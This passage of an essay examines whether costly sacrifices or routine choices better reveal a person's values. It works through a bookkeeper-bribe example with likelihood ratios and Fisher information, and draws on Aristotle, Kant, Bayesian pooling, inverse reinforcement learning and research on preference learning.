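Because £500 is less than £5,000, which is less than £15,000, the honest applicant agrees to the audits and the dishonest one does not. If the employer replaced the audits with a certificate of good character that anyone could buy for £500, both applicants would buy it and the employer would learn nothing. If the certificate cost £8,000, neither would buy it. An expensive act separates people who have a value from people who lack it only if it costs more for those who lack it.

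Joseph Henrich made a related argument about how people learn from each other in a 2009 paper on what he called credibility-enhancing displays. It is easy to say things one doesn't believe, so learners who believed everything they heard would be easy to exploit. They do better to look for acts that a speaker would be unlikely to perform if she were insincere. If a woman tells her neighbours that a certain blue mushroom is safe and then eats a plateful, they have good reason to believe that she thinks so, because eating it would frighten her only if she were lying.

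This seems to conflict with Kant's example, in which the man who shows his sense of duty is the one who finds honesty hard. But both cases involve an act that someone without the value or belief would not have chosen. A shopkeeper who cared only about money would have cheated the tourist, and a liar would not have eaten the mushrooms. The costly-choice view is most defensible when it relies on this comparison, because even a large sacrifice is good evidence of a value only if people without the value would have declined to make it.

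A public sacrifice can therefore convince many people without being good evidence of the chooser's values, because the chooser may expect admiration in return. If the bookkeeper refuses £20,000 in front of the firm's owner and can expect a promotion worth £30,000, refusing brings a gain of £10,000, and Kant's first shopkeeper would have done the same. The most informative sacrifices are often the hardest to observe. A secret refusal is much better evidence than a public one, but it convinces nobody because nobody hears of it.

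Sacrifices may also create the commitment that observers think they reveal. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but found no such pattern among secular ones. Strict rules may have kept out uncommitted people. They may also have made members more committed, since people who have given up meat, alcohol and their property have reason to keep believing it was worthwhile.

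### Panic, reputation and chance

Sceptics reply that a single costly act has too many possible causes. Aristotle recognised this difficulty. His passage on sudden danger comes from a list of five dispositions that people mistake for courage. Some people stand firm because they fear disgrace or punishment. Others know from experience that they are fairly safe, are angry or in pain, are overconfident after past victories, or don't know how dangerous the situation is.

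The last two have close parallels in the bookkeeper's case. She may refuse because she has a rich aunt who always helps her out, or because she thinks the offer is a joke. Aristotle detected such cases by waiting to see what people did once they learned what they were facing. The overconfident and the ignorant run, as the Argives did when they discovered that the troops they had taken for Sicyonians were Spartans. An observer can similarly check whether the bookkeeper still refuses when she sees the cash and knows that her aunt won't pay the rent.

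Reputation is harder to exclude as a motive. Aristotle classed the citizen soldiers' courage as the kind most like true courage, but he thought they faced danger partly for honour and to avoid reproach. Some of them might have run if nobody had been watching. Giving more weight to private choices weakens this objection in cases like the bookkeeper's, though people who refuse an offer in private may still imagine what others would think. Kant doubted that experience could ever settle the matter, and wrote in the *Groundwork* that some hidden motive of self-love might lie behind even an act that looked like pure duty.

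Panic counts against Aristotle's preference for sudden choices, because people with no time to think may flinch, and a man frozen with fear can look like a man standing his ground. Aristotle himself said that passion amounts to genuine courage only when choice and motive are added, and a reflex lacks both. Neither fast nor slow choices are therefore clean evidence of a person's values, since fast ones involve more reflex and slow ones more calculation. But panic is a poor explanation of an act that requires several steps, such as writing a letter to the auditors and posting it.

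The same consideration helps answer the objection that a single choice may reflect chance, as the bookkeeper's answer might if it depended on whether she had slept well. Many commitments that require sacrifice last for months or years, as they did for people who hid fugitives in their homes during the Second World War, and the person has to keep choosing them whatever their mood. These repeated choices provide something like the averaging that favoured routine evidence, and each one involves a real sacrifice. This reply does not apply to a choice that is over in a minute.

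### Giving in and still caring

Suppose instead that the bookkeeper takes the money. She may have cared about honesty all along and given in even though she believed, as she signed, that she ought to refuse. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement weakness of will, and Aristotle devoted much of Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to it. If it is common, failing under pressure is poor evidence that a person lacked the value.

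Baron and Leshner accept that people violate protected values they endorse. They add that someone who discovers she has done so may regret the act and keep the value. They treat values as standards that people endorse on reflection, so failing to meet a standard need not show that a person never held it.

The noisy-choice model handles this badly because it treats lapses as random, while temptation pushes people in one direction, towards the money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise such models in general for not accounting for people's systematic departures from their best options. An observer who used the model would see the bookkeeper yield to several temptations and underestimate how much she cares about honesty.

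The costly-choice view can accommodate much of this by claiming less. The bookkeeper acted dishonestly when honesty would have cost her £20,000, which is direct evidence about how committed she is to honesty, at least with that much money at stake and under that pressure. It is much weaker evidence about whether she values honesty, since people can sincerely value something and still give it up for money. This suggests that refusing to act dishonestly reveals more about a person's values than failing to refuse, the reverse of how observers ordinarily judge. Once an observer has ruled out fear of detection, hope of praise and misunderstanding, a refusal is hard to explain unless she cared about honesty or the people it protects, while a failure could still plausibly come from either indifference or weakness.

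What she does next may help decide between them. She would lose little by apologising, and an indifferent person whose employer had caught her would apologise too. But suppose nobody suspects her, and a month later she returns the £20,000 and tells the owner what she did, knowing he may dismiss her. This second costly choice is hard to explain if she never cared about honesty.

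## The case for inferring commitments from other values and other people

Most bookkeepers never receive an offer like this one, so an observer who waits for it may learn nothing. But people often know how a friend would react to something that has never happened to her, and they can make good guesses about strangers too. On the third view, an observer can infer a person's commitments in the same way, from their other values and from what other people do.

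### Values that serve other values

De Font-Reaulx calls this difficulty the value generalization problem. Even if an observer has seen everything a person ever did and interpreted it all correctly, the person will still care about many outcomes she never had occasion to react to. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. Nobody has yet reacted to some outcomes, such as the use of future technologies or new kinds of disaster. De Font-Reaulx still counts attitudes to these as values, because he defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it.

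Inferring people's values is hard partly because they care about things with no obvious common denominator, such as burgers, free speech, the survival of tigers and whether Liverpool score. The problem would be small if they cared only about pleasure and pain. It also grows with the power of whoever is doing the inferring. A program that could affect most of a person's life would need far more information about her values than one that picks her next song, which needs only her taste in music.

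He answers that people value many things as means to other things. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten his health. Observers can reason from ends to means or from means to ends. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated. An observer who sees her get the injection can infer that she wants to avoid flu.

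De Font-Reaulx expresses this as a formula:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

V(o) is the total value of an outcome *o* to the person, and r(o) is its intrinsic value, meaning what it is worth to her apart from its effects. The sign Σ means that the impacts of *o* on every other outcome *x* are added together. Each impact compares what she can expect with regard to *x* if *o* happens and if it does not. His definition simplifies to:

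Impact(o, x) = (chance of x if o − chance of x if not o) × (value of x − value of not x)

Suppose Miriam values catching flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is −0.06 × −100, or 6. If the injection itself is worth −1 because it hurts, being vaccinated has a total value of 5. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would fall to zero and the total value to −1. The probabilities have to describe what the vaccine would cause. Frail people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so simply comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people could make the vaccine look harmful.

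A single number for how much Miriam likes being vaccinated would leave out her reason, so a machine that had learned only the number might keep offering her the vaccine after she became immune. Similarly, if the bookkeeper values honest accounts only because she thinks an auditor checks every page, an observer who knows this can predict that she will stop caring about them once she learns there is no auditor.

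### When basic values conflict

Suppose the bookkeeper values honest accounts partly because they keep her employed and protect the firm's creditors. An observer could learn how much she cares about her job from how she saves money, and something about her concern for other people from how she treats her neighbours. These observations supply the impact terms in the formula, but not r(o), the value she places on honesty for its own sake. That term is an input, and her other values do not imply it, because it is by definition the part of honesty's value that does not come from serving them.

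Even if she cared about honesty only for the creditors' sake, the observer would need to know how much she cared. The cousin's attitude to scorpions is easy to predict because nearly everything he cares about counts against having one in his bedroom, so the observer doesn't need to know exactly how much he cares about each thing. De Font-Reaulx makes a similar point about unprecedented catastrophes, which would damage most of what people care about. A choice that requires a sacrifice is harder to predict because some of the person's values favour one option and some favour the other.

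Suppose the £20,000 would pay for an operation for the bookkeeper's sister, and the bookkeeper values the operation at 10. If protecting the creditors is worth 8 to her, she will sign the false accounts, and if it is worth 12, she will refuse. Her record fits both numbers because no operation depended on the accounts on the 2,000 ordinary days. The observer needs the numbers to compare the two options with the formula, but a list of the things she cares about does not provide them.

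Smaller trade-offs help a little. Suppose the bookkeeper who spent half an hour arranging a customer's refund also turns down overtime at £20 an hour. Her free half-hour must be worth at least £10 to her, so arranging the refund must be worth at least that much too. But this is only a lower limit, far below £20,000. To infer more, the observer has to assume something about how her concern grows with the stakes.

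### Borrowing from other people

Other people's choices could help to supply the missing evidence. An observer who knew how a hundred other bookkeepers had answered similar offers would have some idea of how this one would answer. De Font-Reaulx accepts that such statistics work well for music, since Spotify can predict whether a listener will like a band she has never heard. He doubts that they would work for everything people care about, because many situations are too personal to have close precedents and some have no precedents at all.

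Statisticians use hierarchical Bayesian models to combine evidence about a person with evidence about others. These models treat each person as a member of a population and estimate both together. The population's influence on a person's estimate depends on how much people differ and how noisy their acts are.

Suppose honesty is a score with a population average of 0. People's true scores have a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the average. A single act reflects the person's score plus noise with a variance of 4. The best estimate of her score from one act is then:

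estimate = 0.2 × her act + 0.8 × population average

The weight of 0.2 is 1/(1 + 4), the share of the variation in acts that comes from differences between people. With *n* acts, the weight on her own average rises to n/(n + 4), which is the reliability the Spearman–Brown formula gives when single acts correlate at 0.2.

Pooling a person's act with the population average reduces the average error. Taking the act at face value would give an average squared error of 4, guessing the population average would give 1, and combining the two gives 0.8. But for people far from the average, the combined estimate is less accurate than taking the act at face value.

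| Person's true score | Average estimate after one act | Average estimate after 25 acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.59 |

After one act, pooling will on average make a person with an exceptional score of 3 look only slightly more honest than most. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly one person in 70 is more than about 2.45 from the average, and for these people pooling gives a larger expected squared error than taking the act at face value. This is a serious weakness in a method for finding commitments, because the people who would refuse almost any bribe may be in this group.

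More acts would correct the estimate only if they too were responses to offers. The population average also has to come from people who received offers, and those people may be unusual, since anyone who wants false accounts will look for a bookkeeper who seems likely to agree.

### Pooling principles instead of cases

When there are no close precedents, one option is to pool what people's choices have in common at a more abstract level. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) proposed that children do this when they infer from a few adults' behaviour how much people owe each other. They define a moral theory as a set of weights on principles for valuing oneself, relatives, members of one's group, everyone, people with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community.

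The learner calculates how much someone values another person by adding up the weights of the principles that apply. Suppose a woman gives relatives a weight of 0.4, members of her group 0.2 and everyone 0.1. Her sister, who belongs to all three categories, gets 0.7, while a stranger abroad gets 0.1. She will tend to help her sister unless the stranger would benefit more than seven times as much. A learner who knows the weights can also predict how she would treat a cousin without ever having seen the two meet.

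The learner assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for their group, and infers the averages and the individual weights together. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, where the learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions. No two decisions were the same, and most came from the learner's relatives and own group. The learner quickly inferred the principles of agents in its own group but remained very uncertain about those in the other group. Pooling information across people therefore helped most with people similar to those the learner had already observed.

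This model handles conflicts between values better than the scorpion example, because every observed decision involved a trade-off between one agent's welfare and another's. However, it assumes that welfare counts in proportion to its amount. In that model, an agent who would give up one unit of welfare so that a stranger gained ten would also give up 1,000 units so that the stranger gained 10,000. The simulated agents follow this rule because the researchers built it into them. Real people might make the small sacrifice and refuse the large one, in which case weights learned from everyday kindness would overstate their commitments.

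Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also propose that people move their principles towards those of the people they value, which would explain why other people are evidence about a person. If so, knowing whom the bookkeeper admires would help an observer predict her answer, perhaps more than knowing what bookkeepers do on average. But the researchers also propose that people revise their principles to fit strong feelings about particular individuals. Someone who grows fond of one member of a group she had looked down on may come to value the whole group, and her old group's average would then be a poor guide to her values.

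In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) drew on this account of moral learning to build a model that learns from human moral judgements, with self-driving cars in mind. Judgements about what a car should do are evidence from real people, but those people do not have to give anything up to make them.

### Two tests with simulated agents

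Two papers from 2026 show how well a program can recover the weights that agents give to different values when the researchers already know those weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first taught a program what each value means by giving it pairs of action sequences, with a figure for how much better one sequence served the value than the other. The program then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer each agent's weights from its behaviour.

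In one simulation, firefighters balanced professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives even at great risk to themselves). The program estimated the weights on these values to within about 0.002 of the true figures, and its predictions of which of two sequences an agent would prefer were correct more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that observers can sometimes learn how an agent resolves conflicts between basic values, at least when its behaviour repeatedly shows how it trades them off.

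The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, where agents chose routes according to fuel use, comfort and travel time. The program again learned to choose the same routes as the agents, and it predicted their preferences between pairs of routes at least 95% of the time. But some of the weights it estimated were wrong. One agent gave no weight to fuel, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to time, and the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on faster roads tended to use less fuel, so different combinations of weights explained the same journeys.

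The mistake would matter if a new road saved one unit of time but used four more units of fuel and was equally comfortable. The agent does not care about fuel, so it would take the road. With the estimated weights, the road scores 0.45 − (4 × 0.15), or −0.15, so the program would predict that the agent avoids it. Honesty and self-interest go together on the bookkeeper's ordinary days much as fuel and time do on these roads. An observer could predict all 2,000 days correctly and still greatly overestimate how much honesty contributed to the bookkeeper's behaviour.

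The conditions were also unusually easy. The program was given what each agent would do in every state, whereas an observer sees only a sample of a real person's acts. The agents also chose by adding up weighted values, which matched the program's model of them.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) added a way to pool preferences across agents. Simulated agents compared action sequences, and a program sorted the agents into groups and estimated one set of weights for each group. The tests involved 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights among them, and 28 drivers with 14 sets, who balanced reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The group weights matched the agents' own preferences about 97% of the time for the firefighters and 91% for the drivers,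 compared with 92% and 89% for an existing algorithm.

The program used only four to six groups for the drivers' 14 sets of weights, so it must have assigned some drivers weights that were not their own. An average of 91% is compatible with larger errors for drivers far from the centre of their group, where we would expect pooling to cause them. As in the other paper, none of the agents were people.

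### Separating values from mistakes

All these methods assume some connection between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who has to infer that connection too. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. They show that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given the right planner.

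The bookkeeper's honest accounts therefore fit someone who values honesty and acts on it competently. They also fit someone who wants nothing and would sign honest pages regardless, and someone who longs to cheat but always does the opposite of what she wants. The last two sound absurd, and it is natural to reject them in favour of the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help. To turn the competent, honest bookkeeper into the incompetent would-be cheat, one only has to reverse the sign of her reward function and planner, which adds almost nothing to the description. An explanation on which she simply does what she does can be even shorter than a realistic account of her aims and weaknesses. (This part of the argument is less formal, because the length of a description depends on the language used. They think it holds for any reasonable one.)

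In their proof, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so even a record of how the bookkeeper would respond to every possible bribe would not solve the problem. The result therefore counts equally against reading values from routine behaviour and from high-stakes choices. This problem is also more serious than the error about the Shanghai roads, which the program could correct by watching agents choose between speed and fuel.

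Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what a person wants or how well she pursues it that observation alone cannot establish. One example in Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Others would cover how to extend someone's preferences to new situations. They think a full list would be prohibitively complex to write by hand, though language models may be able to supply some of this background knowledge.

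Some of these assumptions settle the question the observer wants to answer. If the bookkeeper takes the bribe, she may value honesty but have been too weak to refuse, or she may be indifferent to honesty. An observer who assumes that moral values outrank tastes will lean towards weakness, so the conclusion about her values comes largely from the assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regard each other as irrational and often agree about when someone is being irrational. They take this to show that people share normative assumptions, which gives an observer a reasonable starting point. If nearly everyone who knows the bookkeeper would call her signature a lapse, the observer has some reason to treat it as one. But people's judgements of each other mostly concern familiar situations, and they may agree less about what counts as a mistake in unfamiliar ones.

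### When the methods disagree

The same worry applies to every way of finding out what someone values. An observer can look at what a person does, what she says she wants, what she regrets, or what she would endorse after careful thought. In everyday life these usually agree. Someone who says she hates being late will tend to leave home early and be annoyed with herself when she misses a train. But these may conflict when someone is offered a large bribe. The bookkeeper might say honesty matters most to her, take the money, feel little regret, and still condemn what she did if she thought it through.

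Past agreement between measures of a person's values does not show which one to trust when they disagree. Height is a good guide to age in a primary school but useless in an office full of adults. Measures of values could similarly agree in everyday life because everyday situations don't make them give different results.

An observer can use several methods that fail in different ways and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If the bookkeeper's other values, her colleagues' conduct and her own statements all suggest that she would refuse, the prediction is more reliable than if it rested on one of them. This helps only if the methods are reasonably independent, but all three may depend on evidence from people who have never been tempted. It also doesn't show what to believe when the methods disagree. An observer who averages them still has to decide how much weight to give each,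 which requires a view about what a value is.

A better reply is that a situation can be extreme without making a person's values conflict. A flood about to hit the town where the bookkeeper works would be far outside her experience, but her words, her actions and what she would regret would almost certainly all favour leaving. De Font-Reaulx's method works there because most of what she cares about depends on her staying alive. The £20,000 offer is much less dramatic, but it makes things she cares about conflict, perhaps for the first time. An observer who has never met her can therefore be more confident that she would flee the flood than a colleague of eight years can be that she would refuse the money.

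## How much one choice tells an observer

In eight years of watching, the colleague learned little about how the bookkeeper would respond to the offer, because the bookkeeper probably never came close to falsifying a page. An observer can use the noisy-choice model to calculate how little the colleague learned, and to find cases in which routine choices would reveal a great deal.

Let *c* be the sum for which the bookkeeper would falsify the accounts, and *g* the sum somebody offers her. The model gives:

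P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c − g)))

When the offer is exactly *c*, she is as likely to refuse as to accept, so *c* is her threshold. From here on, β is 0.01 per pound unless stated otherwise, a value chosen only for illustration. At that value, a bookkeeper whose threshold is £1,000 refuses £800 about 88% of the time and £1,200 about 12% of the time.

The formula assumes that people find larger offers harder to refuse. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, found support for this in three experiments with 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Most earlier studies had found no strong effect of the stakes, but here each person faced several stakes, and people cooperated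 more when the stakes were lower. This happened whatever the absolute size of the stakes, which is a problem for the formula because it suggests that *c* may not be a fixed sum. For example, £1,500 may tempt a bookkeeper more if her other offers have all been £50.

### The information in one choice

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes it as the sensitivity of a probability distribution to a change in that number. If a slightly higher or lower *c* would barely change the bookkeeper's chance of refusing, her answer reveals little about *c*.

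Write *p* for P(refuse). If she refuses, the logarithm of the probability of what she did rises with *c* at a rate of β(1 − p) per pound. If she accepts, it falls at a rate of βp. Fisher information is the average of the squares of these rates, weighted by how likely each answer is:

p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of ¼ when *p* is ½, which happens when the offer equals *c*. It is almost zero when *p* is close to 0 or 1, that is, when the choice is easy. For a bookkeeper with a threshold of £1,000:

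| Offer | Chance that she refuses | Choices needed to match one at £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 99.99% | 3,340 |
| £500 | 99.3% | 38 |
| £800 | 88% | 2.4 |
| £1,000 | 50% | 1 |
| £1,200 | 12% | 2.4 |
| £1,500 | 0.7% | 38 |

Information from independent choices adds up, as *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) notes for a more general version of the formula. If cheating would have gained the bookkeeper £50 on each of her 2,000 ordinary days, those days together would carry about 60% of the information in one choice at her threshold.

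The same arithmetic applies to designing experiments. *Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) warns that a sensitive test with a yes-or-no result may still be poor if it pushes the probability of a yes too close to 0 or 1. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives similar advice on choosing which comparisons to use when training language models on human preferences. But to put a question near someone's threshold, the designer has to know roughly where the threshold is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a pilot to estimate where the chooser is indifferent, then concentrates a second set of questions around that point. Someone who only observes the bookkeeper can't do this, because he doesn't control what people offer her.

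### Two thousand small refusals and one large one

Suppose an observer wants to know only whether *c* is £1,000 or £100,000. He can calculate the probability of her record under each hypothesis and divide one by the other. The resulting ratio is the factor by which he should multiply his prior odds.

A bookkeeper with a threshold of £1,000 has a 0.999925 probability of refusing £50 on any one day and a probability of about 0.86 of refusing it on all 2,000 days. A bookkeeper with a threshold of £100,000 is practically certain to refuse every time. An unbroken record is therefore weak evidence for the higher threshold, because it is only about 1.16 times (1/0.86) as likely with that threshold as with the lower one.

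Now suppose somebody offers her £1,500, once, and she refuses. The probability that she would refuse is about 0.0067 if her threshold is £1,000 and practically 1 if it is £100,000, so her refusal favours the higher figure by a factor of about 149. She would have to turn down £50 on about 67,000 working days, which would take more than 260 years, to provide equally strong evidence.

Pressure weakens it. If the offer frightens her so much that her choice is ten times noisier, β is 0.001, and even a bookkeeper with a threshold of £1,000 would refuse about 38% of the time. The factor drops to about 2.6. An observer who began by thinking £1,000 ten times as likely as £100,000 would revise his opinion as follows:

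| Evidence | Factor in favour of £100,000 | Chance that *c* is £100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9% |
| Refuses £50 on 2,000 days | 1.16 | 10% |
| Refuses £1,500 once, ten times noisier | 2.6 | 21% |
| Refuses £1,500 once | 149 | 94% |

On these numbers, the single offer is better evidence than the whole ordinary record, even after a generous allowance for pressure. This is because the two candidate thresholds predict opposite answers at £1,500, which lies between them, but much the same answer at £50, which is far below both.

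The factor of 149 is too high if people sometimes refuse for reasons unrelated to the size of the offer. It falls to about 60 if one bookkeeper in 100 would refuse any offer because she took it for a joke, and to about 9 if one in ten would. Sceptics complain that a single sacrifice has too many possible causes. These figures show how much that weakens the evidence here, and why it is worth checking whether the bookkeeper took the offer seriously.

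The factor of 1.16 is also sensitive to how consistent the bookkeeper is, and this matters more for the dispute. If she were half as consistent on ordinary days (β = 0.005) and had a threshold of £1,000, she would take the £50 about 17 times in 2,000 days. A record without a single lapse would then favour a threshold of £100,000 over one of £1,000 by a factor of about 30 million. The ordinary record is weak evidence only if a person with a low threshold would almost never slip when the temptation is small, and an observer seldom knows how often such people slip. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong people's preferences are, similarly warns that small errors in the estimated values can have large effects when choice probabilities are near 0 or 1.

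The curve's exact shape matters for the same reason. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* gives some reason to expect an S-shape. It assumes that telling nearby values apart takes effort and that people weigh this effort against the benefit of choosing well. If every value is equally likely beforehand and one option becomes steadily more attractive as the value rises, the best response curve is steepest somewhere in the middle and flattens towards the ends. But S-shaped curves can differ a lot in how often they predict that someone with a £1,000 threshold will take £50.

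An observer would learn more from a record that contained a lapse. On the original figures, a bookkeeper with a threshold of £1,000 has about a 14% chance of taking £50 at least once in 2,000 days. If she did, it would be strong evidence that her threshold was far below £100,000, unless she signed the page by mistake. Fisher information averages over the answers she might give, so it includes the possibility of a lapse. An observer who has seen 2,000 honest pages knows there was no lapse, and has learned less than that average.

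### What a refusal leaves open

A refusal gives only a lower bound on the bookkeeper's threshold, *c*. Her refusal of £1,500 is strong evidence against a threshold of £1,000, but it doesn't distinguish £10,000 from £100,000, because she would almost certainly have refused at either threshold. Her chance of refusing keeps rising with *c*, so the best-fitting value for a record of only refusals is always infinity.

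The bound is also imprecise because of noise. Someone with a threshold of £1,200 would still refuse £1,500 about one time in 20. The observer can conclude that *c* is probably not much below £1,500, but learns nothing about how far above that it may be.

Refusing a larger offer would raise the bound. If she also refuses £20,000, her threshold is probably at least about £20,000, though she might still take £25,000. No series of refusals could show that she has no threshold, because someone whose threshold is just above the largest offer would also refuse them all.

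Only an acceptance sets an upper bound on a person's threshold. If the bookkeeper refuses £20,000 and later takes £30,000, her threshold is roughly between the two, provided it did not move in the meantime. This is a problem for the costly-choice view, whose best examples are people who never gave in. Their refusals are good evidence of commitment, but an observer cannot tell from refusals alone who was more committed. To estimate their thresholds, the observer would have to assume something about how thresholds vary among people, and the estimates would depend partly on that assumption.

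### Routine choices near a threshold

None of this counts against routine choices in general. On some evenings the bookkeeper can either help a neighbour with his tax return for nothing or take paid work. Let *c* now stand for the pay at which she would leave the neighbour to manage alone. If the jobs usually pay about that much, each evening is a choice close to her threshold, and 400 evenings fix *c* with a standard error, or typical error in the estimate, of:

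1 / √(400 × 0.01² × ¼) = £10

The jobs don't have to pay exactly *c*. If each paid £50 above or below *c*, the standard error would be about £10.30. These frequent, low-stakes choices reveal how she trades her time against kindness far more precisely than a single bribe reveals her honesty.

Psychologists have built experiments on this principle. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, a review of such work, describes a task in which people choose between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of painful electric shocks. On some trials the shocks go to the person choosing, and on others to an anonymous stranger. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* estimates each person's aversion to causing harm from these choices. Leaving out an adjustment for losses, the model is:

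ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

ΔV is the value to the chooser of switching to another option, Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for more money. The closer κ is to 1, the more a person will pay to prevent a single shock. A person is indifferent between the options when ΔV is zero, which happens at κ/(1 − κ) units of money per shock. If the unit is a pound, that is about 67p per shock for someone with a κ of 0.4. The fitted model correctly predicted 84% of choices in one study and 85% in another.

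*Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* turns such values into choice probabilities with the same S-shaped formula as the bookkeeper's, except that its consistency parameter is γ instead of β. The experimenters also use many trials. In *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment*, each person made 96 choices about shocks to themselves and 96 about shocks to someone else. *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* describes 42 pairs of options, with 1 to 20 shocks and between 10p and £20, which the researchers fitted to the points at which a simulated chooser would be indifferent. (Participants in that task judged how blameworthy the harmful option would be instead of choosing for themselves.)

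Even bribes can produce informative choices when they are small and frequent. In the experiments in *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders*, participants with power over the outcome accepted about 62% of bribes when a third party was involved, compared with about 83% of similar offers that were not bribes. If each participant took 62% of bribes, p(1 − p) would be about 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. A group in which some people always accept and others always refuse could have the same average, but acceptance rates varied around the average by only about 23 percentage points, so many participants probably accepted some bribes and refused others.

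Such choices measure the trade the person was actually making. From the bookkeeper's 400 evenings, an observer can work out the pay at which she stops helping a neighbour with his taxes. That is not the amount for which she would falsify accounts, and the precision of the £10 figure doesn't make it any safer to infer one from the other.

### What noise costs

Noise is especially damaging at the threshold, where the information in a choice is β²/4, so a choice that is ten times noisier carries a hundredth of the information. If fear made choices that much noisier, an observer would need a hundred frightened choices at the threshold to learn as much as from one calm one. This is a serious problem for an observer who relies on crises, because he is unlikely to see more than one or two.

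Some evidence suggests that noise varies between decisions for reasons other than fear. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) draws on more than 66,000 decisions, on problems that include 662 in which the options differed in several respects and 1,097 about sooner or later rewards. It mainly tested whether people chose differently when they met the same problem again, and found that choices were noisier when the options were harder to trade off. A choice between £20,000 and a clear conscience looks like a hard comparison, so β could be low for the offer even if nobody threatens the bookkeeper.

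People also change their minds about moral questions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports studies in which people judged some moral scenarios more than once, and their answers were least stable for controversial ones. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and there was no evidence that they were careless. Controversial scenarios may be ones where many people are near their threshold, and the noisy-choice model predicts more changes of mind there even when β stays the same. The unstable answers therefore don't by themselves show that β was lower for those scenarios.

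How long a person takes over a choice can give an observer information that the choice itself does not. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) finds that people deciding whether to be generous took longest when the model predicted that they were close to indifferent. *Time will tell* (2018) proves that response times can often reveal which of two options a person prefers, even without assumptions about how the noise behaves. So easy choices may be slightly more informative than the formula suggests. If two bookkeepers both refused £50 on 2,000 days but one always hesitated, an observer would have some reason to think her threshold was lower. But she might just be slow, so he would need to know how long she takes over other decisions.

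### The doctor's threshold

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) reaches a similar result without noise in the choices. It studies inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and infers how she weighs one kind of mistake against the other.

Their main example is an emergency-room doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The patient's records and test results imply some probability *q* that he is having one. Treating a patient who is not having a heart attack costs *c*, and failing to treat one who is costs 1 − c. (Laidlaw and Russell show that the costs of all four possible outcomes reduce to this one number, which lies between 0 and 1 if the right decision is always better than the wrong one.) The expected cost of treating is (1 − q)c and the expected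 cost of not treating is q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good whenever:

q ≥ c

So *c* is again a threshold, but now it is a probability instead of a sum of money. A doctor with a *c* of 0.1 thinks missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, so the doctor treats any patient with at least a 10% chance of having one.

Doctors seem to have different thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports that clinicians from several countries suggested performing advanced surgery on a tumour at thresholds between 5% and 40% for the probability of malignancy. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 operations on benign tumours for each operation on a malignant one, while a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two.

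Each decision gives the observer one bound on the doctor's threshold for treatment. If she treats a patient whose chance of a heart attack is 30%, her threshold is at most 30%. If she sends home a patient whose chance is 10%, her threshold is above 10%. A refused bribe gives the same kind of bound. The observer can find the doctor's threshold by narrowing the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

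Laidlaw and Russell prove how many decisions are enough. To estimate *c* to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the observer needs a number of decisions *m* such that:

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

Here p_c is roughly the density of patients whose probability of a heart attack is close to the threshold *c*. More exactly, a random patient must have at least a p_c × ε chance of falling within ε above the threshold, and at least the same chance of falling within ε below it.

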